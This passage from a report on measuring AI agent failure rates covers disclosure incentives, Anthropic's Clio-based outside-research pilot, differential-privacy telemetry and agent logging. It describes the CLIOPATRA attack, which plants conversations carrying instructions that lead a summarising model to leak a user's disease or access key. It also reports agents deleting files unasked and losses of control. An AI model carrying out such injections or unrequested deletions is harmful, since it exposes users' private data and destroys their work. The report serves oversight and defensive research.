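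The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, once they knew to look for it. They already had a record of the incident but no reason to connect it with an AI model, a connection only Anthropic could easily have made.

A law that required companies to report only the incidents they know about would reward them for not looking. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring companies to publish how many sessions they searched and how many planted failures their detectors found.

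Such figures might even help a company. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If the 80 or so losses of control all came from that review, they would be fewer than one in ten million runs. The two figures may not cover the same runs, one incident can involve hundreds of agents, and outsiders don't know what the review missed. Failures in testing also don't show how often agents fail in customers' use. Still, a well-documented rate that low would probably reassure people more than a list of incidents without the total number of runs.

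### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them which logs exist and what the entries mean. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

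OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company describes "a significant breach of trust" and denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns (AFP, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It hasn't published the specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

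Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR during the investigation, says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company was still developing its policies for such work at the time.

The other two, Balesni and Wang, describe different circumstances. Balesni was working on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models easy to monitor. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she later opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

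The accounts of Korbak's and Balesni's work conflict most directly over whether the rules were clear. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and what each person shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what its staff share. If employees could decide alone which logs to share, the protection of customers' secrets would depend on each employee's judgment, and the company would have a reason to admit fewer evaluators.

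But unclear rules can restrict access even if OpenAI was right about all three people. An employee who fears dismissal will probably answer an evaluator's questions as narrowly as possible. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organizations. A written list of what employees may share, and who can approve sharing anything else, would protect both them and the company's secrets.

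### Making disclosure less costly

Companies could reduce the risk to each of them by publishing a pooled failure rate. Suppose three companies count the same kind of failure in the same way:

| Company | Sessions | Failures | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 100 | 1 |
| B | 10 million | 300 | 3 |
| C | 10 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| All three | 30 million | 2,400 | 8 |

If only the bottom row is public, nobody can use it to show that a particular company's agent is dangerous. An insurer or legislator could learn from the pooled rate how common the failure is, but it would barely help a hospital choose among the three agents. Publishing the lowest and highest rates as well, without names, would at least show the hospital that the choice matters.

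Pooling figures offers little secrecy with two companies, because each can subtract its own figures to get the other's. With three, company A has a reason to leave the pool and advertise its rate of 1. If B did the same, anyone could calculate C's rate. Pooling gives the most protection to the company with the worst rate, so it may not last unless the law requires it, though the public would learn more if companies left in this way.

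Delayed publication works well for security details and for methods that lose their value when the next model appears. It is less suitable for failure rates, since most customers may be using a different agent after a year. A delay of a few months would give a company time to check its figures. The schedule should be fixed in advance, because a company that can choose the date can hold back poor figures until it has better ones. Delay doesn't remove the legal risk, because a court can treat an old failure rate as evidence of what the company knew at the time.

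A law could address that risk more directly by stopping litigants from using a voluntarily published failure rate as evidence of fault, much as some aviation schemes protect people who report safety problems. To qualify, a company would have to tell affected organizations promptly, preserve the logs and publish all the failures it counted. The protection should cover only the published rate. If it also covered the logs, a company could hide the evidence of a serious incident by including the incident in a report, and people harmed by an agent would struggle to prove their case. Even a well-designed law wouldn't prevent bad publicity, so some companies would publish only if they had to.

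Employees need a separate protection. In a 2024 open letter, current and former AI company staff asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). Protecting employees who go public as a last resort is harder to reconcile with keeping customers' secrets than protecting those who report to a regulator or a vetted evaluator. An employee who found that the company was hiding a high failure rate could give a regulator the number of failures and the method used to count them, without handing over customers' logs.

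## Questions that the company runs for outside researchers

Outside researchers can write questions for an AI company to run on its logs. The company runs them on its own computers, and the researchers receive only counts and general descriptions, never the logs. In 2026, Anthropic tried this with three research groups, using Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a system it had built for its own studies. The arrangement exposes users far less than handing over logs would, and it lets outsiders choose what to study. So far it is a poor way to measure rare failures, because nobody reads the underlying sessions to check the counts.

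### How a run works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often coding agents delete files that nobody asked them to delete. The system works roughly as follows, according to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026):

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. A model reads each conversation and answers the researcher's questions about it. Some questions allow free text, such as "What did the agent delete?", and others ask for a number or a choice from a list.
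3. Software counts the numbers and choices, and sorts the free-text answers into groups with similar meanings.
4. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few users, or merges it with others.
5. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and another model can check the descriptions for private information.
6. Anthropic's staff review the groups and release them to the researcher.

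How Anthropic draws the sample can change the result. Tamkin and colleagues drew whole conversations for some analyses. For others, they drew individual replies and kept one per conversation, which favors long conversations because they contain more replies. Suppose half of all conversations have five replies and a failure rate of 0.1%, and the other half have 45 replies and a failure rate of 0.9%. The true rate per conversation is 0.5%, but a sample drawn by reply would give about 0.8%.

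Computing costs are unlikely to limit the size of the sample. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Agent sessions are much longer than chats, but even if each cost 100 times as much to analyze, a million sessions would cost about $49,000.

### What the accuracy tests covered

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The test itself may explain part of the drop, because the model that wrote these conversations was evasive and some categories overlapped.

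Anthropic's staff also checked some real conversations by hand and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. The usual mistake was to leave out some of the requests in a long conversation that covered several topics. Such omissions are worrying for agents, because a summary could leave out an unrequested deletion that was one step among a hundred. The staff also found that about 3% of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there.

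An error rate of 3% hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether people use Claude more for coding or for writing. But in a sample of 250,000 conversations, it would affect 7,500, while a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations would appear in only 25.

The tests also mostly covered what people were discussing, and Anthropic says not to cite the accuracy figures when the question is about how a model behaved. In the closest test, a model rated how harmful each conversation was, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, which is good enough for ranking conversations but doesn't give a sensitivity or a specificity.

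### The 2026 pilot

Anthropic's partners in the pilot were METR and two university groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Anthropic already knew all three and trusted them to tolerate the pilot's flaws. The partners wrote the questions, Anthropic's researchers helped with the wording, and together they tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff then reviewed the final versions.

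Each partner received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code sessions from before and after the release of a new model so that it could compare usage. All three samples excluded business and API customers, and METR's included only users who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

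METR's study was therefore the only one about agents, and it included no business accounts. The obstacle isn't technical, since Anthropic analyzed a million API transcripts from November 2025 for its own report on how often Claude succeeds at tasks, according to The Decoder.

The contracts let Anthropic review results on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish whatever they found. "Confidential information" could cover a great deal, but Anthropic changed little in practice. It altered or removed only these shares of the free-text groups:

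| Partner | Product | Groups altered or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic withdrew all the results for that question because it suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. Anthropic told the partners why it had altered or removed each group. It says it shared most evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how users got around its safeguards.

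These shares are small for most purposes but large for studying a rare failure, since 2.96% of METR's sample is about 7,400 sessions. People who were trying to get around the safeguards may also have had the agents that misbehaved most.

Only the Stanford project has produced a full paper so far. In early December 2026, Anthropic's page still listed the write-ups from Oxford and METR as unfinished. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that in 72% of conversations, the user led the work and Claude assisted. About half of conversations (49.7%) contained some friction, such as a misunderstood request, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of those. The friction came from users as well as the model, and the sample excluded Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so these figures are not failure rates for agents.

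The Stanford results also show how easily a percentage's denominator can be left out. In announcing the pilot, Anthropic (2026) wrote that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. Shao and colleagues give the figure as 56% of the conversations they could assess, and 34% of all conversations contained no actionable task. If that 34% is the portion they couldn't assess, people delegated consequential tasks in about 37% of all conversations.

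METR is using the pilot to estimate how much time coding agents save. Earlier in the year, it tried a similar method on its own staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven employees and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, but the researcher thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. METR's early results from the pilot suggest that newer models save users more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with known times from a study of developers.

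Oxford is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Its early results link refusals and disagreement from Claude to users pushing back.

The pilot showed that outsiders can run their own studies this way, but it hasn't yet tested the method for measuring how often agents do damage, because no partner set out to measure that. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. It also found the process slow and demanding on staff, which could limit future access more than the cost of computing does.

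### The privacy audit and a published attack

Before releasing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, along with a list of the harms it wanted to prevent. The researchers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits for the audit, with more available if they needed it. They couldn't identify any user.

They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from that software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since the link didn't lead to any identifiable person, small group or organization. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which should protect privacy better but will also hide more of the rare failures that safety researchers want to count.

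The auditors searched finished results for private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked an earlier stage by planting conversations for the system to analyze. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age and one of his symptoms, and wants to know which disease he discussed with Claude. If a group needs at least 50 conversations to be released, the attacker plants 49 about a similar patient, and the man's own conversation brings the total to 50. The planted conversations also contain instructions that get the model to name the disease when it describes the group.

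Annamalai and colleagues tried this on their own copy of the system, with 1,000 WildChat conversations and invented medical chats as targets. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack identified the right disease for 39% of the targets, compared with 22% for a model using only the known facts. A more cautious version of the attack gave an answer only when a released description contained the disease. It produced answers for 17% of the targets, all of them correct.

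Across four families of models, the attack extracted the disease from 163 group descriptions, and the automatic privacy check rejected none of them. Tamkin and colleagues had used a similar check to conclude that their final descriptions contained no private information, so that result now looks less reassuring.

In a version of the attack aimed at coding, Annamalai and colleagues recovered the access key from 56 of 100 invented chats. A company could reduce this risk by removing keys with ordinary pattern-matching software before any model summarizes the log.

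The attack is much harder on a large sample. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations but 2% in a sample of 100,000. The real system also analyzes only a sample of the traffic. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and there would still be a 99% chance that the target's conversation wasn't in it.

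Anthropic makes a similar argument and adds that it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant anything. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the partners or their acquaintances may know the details of a study in advance, and that criminals already run large numbers of automated accounts. The risk to any one user in the pilot was probably tiny. But Anthropic can't rely on a model to detect leaks, especially if it opens the program to many more researchers.

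### What the system has shown about agents

The widest view of agents comes from Anthropic's own study of autonomy, published in February 2026, which used the same system. Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 tool calls from its API, using the text around each call. The study's main estimates were reassuring:

- Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.
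- A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%.
- The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, in 80%.

With a sample this large, the 0.8% figure has a margin of sampling error of only about 0.02 percentage points. Mistakes by the model could distort it far more. If the model wrongly labeled one in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the actions counted in the 0.8% would be reversible.

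An irreversible action isn't necessarily a failure either, since most people who ask an agent to send an email want it sent. To get a failure rate, Anthropic would have to count only the irreversible actions that nobody had authorized. Some of the calls also came from tests. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security evaluations, but it couldn't separate these from real use.

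Because Anthropic can't reliably join API calls into sessions, the 0.8% figure also doesn't measure how many sessions included an irreversible action. With 25 tool calls in every session, about 18% of sessions would include at least one irreversible call if those calls were spread at random, but only 2% would if they came in batches of ten.

The 73% is an upper bound. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that the model was nearly always right when it labeled a call as having no human involvement, but sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was involved. Human involvement was lower for more complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest.

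Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions as successful, partly successful, failed, or lacking a clear goal. The model also checked for concrete evidence of success, such as passing tests. Success was verified this way in 15% of sessions by apparent novices, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate skill.

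This is closer to a base rate for agents, because it has a defined outcome, a unit and a population. But the invented session in which the agent deleted a year of customer exports could well count as a verified success, because the test passed. The study also excluded sessions that automated software started without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

### Why the size of a group is not a base rate

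Anthropic strongly recommends against reporting a group's share of sessions as a failure rate, for example reporting a rate of 1% if a released group titled "Agent deleted files without permission" contained 1% of sessions. It gave its partners a guide to interpreting the results, which describes several ways such a number can be misleading.

A question may push the model to give an answer even when a session contains nothing relevant. If researchers ask "What did the agent do wrong?" about every session, the model will report something wrong, however trivial, in nearly all of them. In Anthropic's example, a model asked about each user's attitude to running might answer that someone who wanted book recommendations prefers to sit still. The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier pick out the relevant sessions first.

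The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated, because the instructions for naming groups slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior. This helps researchers find abuse but makes it harder to measure accurately. For example, a correct answer that Claude gave without hedging may end up in a group labeled "overconfidence".

The sorting is partly random, so two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group per question, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A session in which the agent fixed a bug and deleted a database might count only as a bug fix.

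Anthropic therefore recommends classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and free-text groups to find out what each category contains. A researcher could ask, "Did the agent delete anything without the user's request or agreement?" and limit the answers to "yes", "no" and "can't tell".

Even then, the count depends heavily on the question's wording. Suppose agents delete something valuable without permission in 100 sessions, and delete only temporary files they had created in another 900. With the question above, the count would probably be 1,000. Adding the words "that existed before the session began" would reduce it to 100.

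Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The partners couldn't do the same, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

The Stanford team checked each question on ten WildChat conversations. The model agreed with the researchers 56% of the time at first, and the team revised the wording until agreement reached 100%. But the team measured that final score on the same conversations it had used to improve the questions. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of only 74%. The team also had to extend some scales from five points to six, because the model kept choosing the middle value.

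WildChat is an especially poor dataset for trying out questions about agents, since it contains almost no agent work. SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, would be much better. Researchers could read its sessions and check the linked code to see what the agent had changed.

### How a real failure can disappear

Suppose METR's next study covers 250,000 coding sessions, and agents delete something important without permission in 100 of them. Assume that the model recognizes every case and that a group needs at least 50 sessions for release, the minimum that Annamalai and colleagues used in their test. The researchers ask a free-text question about what the agent deleted, and the software sorts the answers like this:

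| What the agent deleted | Sessions | Large enough for release? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 45 | No |
| Databases | 30 | No |
| Customer files | 25 | No |
| Any of these, counted with a yes-or-no question | 100 | Yes |

The free-text results would contain no group about unrequested deletions, or the system might merge these sessions into a larger group about managing files. A researcher could easily conclude that the failure never happened. The yes-or-no question would give the correct total of 100 sessions, or one in 2,500.

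If the researchers asked only about customer files, even the fixed question would produce too few cases for the category to appear in the results. Agents would have destroyed customer files in one session in 10,000, or 100 times a day if people ran a million sessions daily. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't useful for finding rare but serious behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

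Readers can sometimes work out the missing number. If Anthropic reported that 249,975 of 250,000 sessions were "no" and suppressed the "yes" count, anyone could subtract and get 25. Anthropic knows this and doesn't treat it as a privacy harm unless the number reveals something about an identifiable person. It would be simpler to report the 25. A minimum size makes sense for a detailed description of what a few people did, but a bare total from 250,000 sessions reveals almost nothing about any of them.

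Anthropic could also use more sessions. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a newer system that samples conversations every day. If Anthropic ran the same question on 250,000 Claude Code sessions a month, it would expect about 300 cases involving customer files in a year. But if those cases were spread evenly over ten models and products, each would have only about 30.

### Errors that nobody can check

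So far the example has assumed that the model answers correctly. Suppose it still answers "yes" for all 100 sessions with an unrequested deletion, but also for one harmless session in 1,000. It would then count about 250 harmless sessions as failures, and the researcher would receive a total of about 350.

Researchers with access to the logs could read the 350 sessions and discard the false positives. Outside researchers in Anthropic's program can't do this, and the company says its own staff don't read the underlying conversations either when they use the system for research. Correcting the total for the detector's errors would also require labeled sessions. The rule against reading conversations, which protects users, therefore prevents the best check on the result.

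Some checks don't require anyone to read the logs. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic compared the model's classifications with records that the software keeps automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or changing code showed code changes in those records. A similar comparison might confirm that an agent deleted a file, but not that the user wanted to keep it.

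The results also don't show which sessions came from the same user. The 100 deletions might have happened to 100 developers or mostly to a few. Without that information, researchers can't resample whole users to get a realistic margin of error, but Anthropic could calculate the margin itself and release only that number.

Comparisons between two models, such as METR's before-and-after design, are more reliable than absolute rates, but only if the detector makes the same mistakes on both models.

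Anthropic's safety staff already use the same system without minimum group sizes, and they can trace results to accounts. A few authorized employees may then read conversations that the system has flagged. Anthropic could use this process to run an outside researcher's question, have authorized staff read the 350 flagged sessions, and release the confirmed total of 100. Staff could also label a sample of unflagged sessions to estimate how many failures the model had missed.

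This would expose a few hundred sessions to people who already handle such material. It would need a legal basis, and outsiders would have to trust the employees' judgment about their own company's product. But it would turn an unverified count into a figure much closer to a base rate.

### Similar systems at other companies

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have comparable systems for studying their own users' conversations, though none of them seems to run questions for outsiders as Anthropic did. Annamalai and colleagues describe the three designs. Microsoft's system, which the company has used on medical chats, is the most like Anthropic's. Software removes identifying details, and models then summarize the conversations and sort them into groups. Google's system, ATLAS, also removes personal details and summarizes conversations before assigning them to categories.

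OpenAI's design is the best suited to measuring rates. After removing personal details, it applies five classifiers with fixed labels and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. Fixed labels keep one failure from being split among several groups. They also leave less room for leaks, because an attacker can't get a model to write a revealing description if the model can only choose from a list. But a failure that affected only 25 users in the sample would not appear in the results.

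If all four companies ran the same question about unrequested deletions, their rates still wouldn't be directly comparable, because each would use a different model to read the logs. They could reduce this problem by also running the question on the same few thousand hand-labeled public coding sessions. Outsiders could read those sessions and see how many unrequested deletions each company's model missed.

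## Telemetry that counts failures without collecting logs

Telemetry is information that software sends automatically about how it is working, such as a crash report. An agent's software could use it to count failures on the user's machine. At the end of each session, the software would check whether the agent had, without being asked, deleted anything that existed before the session began. It would then report a 1 if it had and a 0 if it had not, and the log would stay on the user's machine.

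Counts like these could cover sessions that AI companies can't share because they never had the full logs, such as sessions with open-weight models that people run on their own hardware.

Even a single digit can be sensitive, because whoever receives a 1 from a particular developer's machine knows that developer's agent deleted something. Engineers can hide the individual answers in several ways, and the method they choose determines whether a rare failure is still visible in the total.

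### What epsilon means

Adding up the answers doesn't protect people enough. Someone who knows the answers from 19 of a company's 20 developers can subtract them from the total and get the twentieth. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise, so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were left out. In the definition that Annamalai and colleagues use, a method M is differentially private if

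Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results. A small epsilon (ε) means that one record can hardly change how likely any result is. Delta (δ) allows a tiny probability of exceeding that limit, and the examples below set it to zero.

Suppose a manager suspects that a particular session contained an unrequested deletion. Even if the manager knows the outcome of every other session, the published count can strengthen the suspicion only up to a limit:

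| Epsilon | A suspicion of 1% can become at most | A suspicion of 50% can become at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04% | 51% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each session is a record, a developer with 200 sessions gets much weaker protection for their work as a whole. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well. A company that advertises a low epsilon should at least state what it counts as one record.

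### Randomized answers on each device

With randomized answers, the user doesn't have to trust the recipient, because each device sometimes sends the wrong answer on purpose. For an epsilon of 1, it works like this:

1. The agent's software works out the true answer for the session, 1 or 0.
2. It sends the true answer with a probability of 73% and the opposite answer with a probability of 27%. The first probability is e (about 2.7) times the second.
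3. The recipient counts the 1s and corrects the total for the expected number of wrong answers.

A 1 no longer shows that a session failed, since most 1s come from harmless sessions. But those 1s also make rare failures hard to count. Suppose agents delete something without being asked in 100 of a million sessions, and each session sends one report. With no failures, the recipient would expect about 268,940 reports of 1. The 100 failures add only about 46, while the random answers give the total a standard deviation of about 443. To correct for the wrong answers, the recipient divides the excess over 268,940 by 0.46. This turns the 46 back into 100 but also raises the standard error to about 960, so the estimate could easily be 1,000 or −800 failures.

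For n sessions, the standard error is √(n × e^ε) / (e^ε − 1). It grows with the square root of n, while the number of failures grows in proportion to n, so a larger sample helps. But reducing the standard error to 10% of the failures would take about nine billion sessions. The method works much better for common failures. If 5% of the million sessions had failed, the standard error would still be 960, or about 2% of the 50,000 failures.

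Software companies first used randomized answers for questions of this common kind. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes Google's version, which collects statistics from software on users' machines. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) reports that Apple deployed a similar system, and gives an example of how inaccurate the method can be when the privacy is strong. In it, a phone maker wants to know how many of a million phones have a sensitive app, and each phone flips its answer 49% of the time (an epsilon of 0.04). If 1% of the phones have the app, the phone maker will wrongly conclude about a third of the time that none do.

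*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a newer design, for AI software, that has the same weakness. Each device adds noise to its own measurements, sends them in batches of at least 1,000, and stops sending when it has used up its privacy budget, the total epsilon allowed. The device never records the text of queries. But batching doesn't remove the noise already added to each report. With an epsilon of 1 per report, the total for a million sessions would have a standard error of about 1,400.

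### Secure aggregation

Servers can also add up answers that they can't read. Prio does this by splitting each answer into random-looking shares. In this small example with three devices and two servers, the numbers wrap around at 101, much as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12:

| | True answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Device 2 | 0 | 80 | 21 |
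| Device 3 | 0 | 14 | 87 |
| Total after wrapping | 1 | 30 | 72 |

Device 1 picks 37 at random as its first share. Its second share must be 65, because 37 + 65 is 102, which wraps around to 1. Neither share reveals anything on its own, since every number from 0 to 100 was equally likely. Each server adds up its shares and publishes only the total. The two totals, 30 and 72, add up to 102, which wraps around to 1, the correct number of failures. A real system wraps at a number larger than the number of devices.

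A faulty or malicious device could send shares that add up to 50 instead of 0 or 1. Prio therefore requires each device to attach a proof that its answer is valid, which the servers can check without seeing the answer. In a test with five servers around the world, this made collection 5.7 times slower than with no privacy protection. An older kind of proof made it 267 times slower.

*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of an internet standard for this approach. The October 2026 draft uses exactly two servers and counts each report only once. Users' answers stay private if at least one server follows the protocol, so the servers should belong to organizations that are unlikely to collude.

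The total can still expose someone, because neither Prio nor the draft standard adds noise by default. An attacker could submit 999,999 invented reports alongside one real report, then subtract the invented ones from the total to learn what the real one contained. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that both servers add noise, so that users are still protected if one server is dishonest. If each server adds enough noise for an epsilon of 1, the count of 100 failures has a standard error of about 2.

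### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory that even the computer's operator can't read, called a trusted execution environment. The processor also issues a signed statement, or attestation, of exactly which program it is running. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how Google uses such hardware:

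1. The user's device encrypts the data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process it and with what privacy settings.
2. Before uploading, the device checks that the policy and the software that manages the keys appear in a public register, where outsiders can inspect them.
3. The key-management software, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs that the policy allows.
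4. Inside the protected hardware, a language model reads the data and answers a question about each upload.
5. A program adds up the answers and releases only the total with noise added. The key-management software keeps track of how often each upload has contributed to a result.

Here the log leaves the user's device, but nobody at the company should be able to read it. A language model on a server can then judge the session, whereas a small program on a laptop might only be able to apply simple rules. If the server adds noise once, to the total, the standard error for the count of the 100 failures is about 1.4.

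Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the hardware's protections, an attacker might learn something from the length of the encrypted data, a program's running time, or its pattern of memory use. Their privacy guarantee also assumes that the chip's manufacturer doesn't collude with the company that runs the system.

The three methods can offer the same epsilon and still ask users to trust very different people:

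| Method | Who could expose individual answers | Standard error for 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized answers | Nobody who receives the reports | About 960 |
| Secure aggregation with noise | The two servers, if they collude | About 2 |
| Protected hardware | The chip's manufacturer, or someone who breaks the protection | About 1.4 |
| Ordinary server that adds noise | The company that runs it | About 1.4 |

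With every method, users also have to trust the software on their own devices.

A standard error of 1.4 hardly matters, because the number of failures would vary by about 10 from one million sessions to the next by chance. For rare failures, adding noise is also better than setting a minimum group size, which companies often do to protect privacy. A company with a minimum of 50 would have to hide a count of 25 deletions of customer files, but with noise it could publish the count with a standard error of 1.4 and give users a stronger privacy guarantee.

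### What Google has measured so far

Google runs the hardware system for Recorder, a voice-recording app on its Pixel phones. A language model sorts transcripts by topic, such as reminders or business meetings, and Google receives only the noisy totals. The system uses transcripts only from people who have turned on a setting to help improve the app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the guarantee as an epsilon of 1 per user. Cheu and colleagues define one record as a single upload, so the two descriptions agree only if each user contributes one upload.

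Google's current workloads are a long way from judging an agent's work. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that they process up to about 100,000 inputs per batch, using a model with only four billion parameters. A model that small can probably recognize a shopping list, but it might miss an unrequested deletion among 100 tool calls. A failure that happened once in 10,000 sessions would appear only about ten times per batch. Google plans to use faster chips and larger models.

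Lagzdin and Ramage say the system can also have a model rate the accuracy of Recorder's summaries, which is closer to counting failures. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) say Google similarly plans to use private totals for SafetyCore, which supports safety features on Android phones, to measure how often its classifiers correctly detect threats. Their design combines secure aggregation with protected hardware. Each phone's results stay encrypted until the system has added them up, so someone who broke into the hardware still couldn't read them individually.

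The largest of these studies of AI use, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, and the published statistics have a total epsilon of at most 0.04 per conversation. One question was whether the user had discarded an image and started again with almost the same prompt, which is at least a rough sign of failure. In conversations about social media trends, users did this about twice as often as they asked for a small change.

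At an epsilon of 0.04, the phone maker in Prio's example could barely detect an app on 1% of phones. Google could get useful results at that level because it added noise to totals rather than to each answer, and because it included only a random sample of conversations. Sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee because any given conversation probably isn't in the data. For example, analyzing a random 1% of sessions with an epsilon of 1 gives an overall epsilon of about 0.017. But a 1% sample of the million agent sessions would contain only about one of the 100 failures, so sampling also makes rare events harder to study.

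Google ran that study with Urania, a system that can also look for topics nobody specified in advance (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Urania*). The system groups similar conversations and adds noise to the positions of the groups. A model then picks up to five keywords for each conversation in a sample, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model describes each group using the group's most common keywords, without seeing any conversations. The mathematical limit on what the descriptions reveal holds even if an attacker plants conversations.

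This kind of open search loses a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's results with those of a similar system that had no formal privacy guarantee. Urania covered 91% of the other system's topics with no noise, 72% at the loosest privacy setting and only 8% at the strictest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total epsilon of about 5, which could in theory raise a suspicion from 1% to 60%. A language model usually chose Urania's descriptions over the other system's, but a well-written description of a common topic doesn't help someone looking for a rare one.

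*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions an analyst wants answered. The system finds some categories in the data and asks a model to suggest others that might be missing. On WildChat, it answered 12.7 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly than the best earlier method. It still releases a category found in the data only if that category's noisy count passes a threshold, which rises as the system divides its privacy budget among more questions. Dividing the budget into 20 equal parts makes the noise about 4.5 times larger.

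### What agent software already records

None of these systems counts failures by agents, but much agent software already produces detailed telemetry. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still marked as in development, extend the standard to agents, with separate records for creating an agent, starting it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Claude Code can send the conversation's ID and the names of the model and tool in this format, according to Honeycomb, a monitoring company.

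These records alone would not be enough to find the failure in the invented session where the agent deleted customer exports. The command `rm -r data/customer_exports_2025` ran without an error, so the telemetry would mark it as successful. A count of tool errors would therefore leave out the deletion, but it would probably include the failing test before it, where the agent had done nothing wrong.

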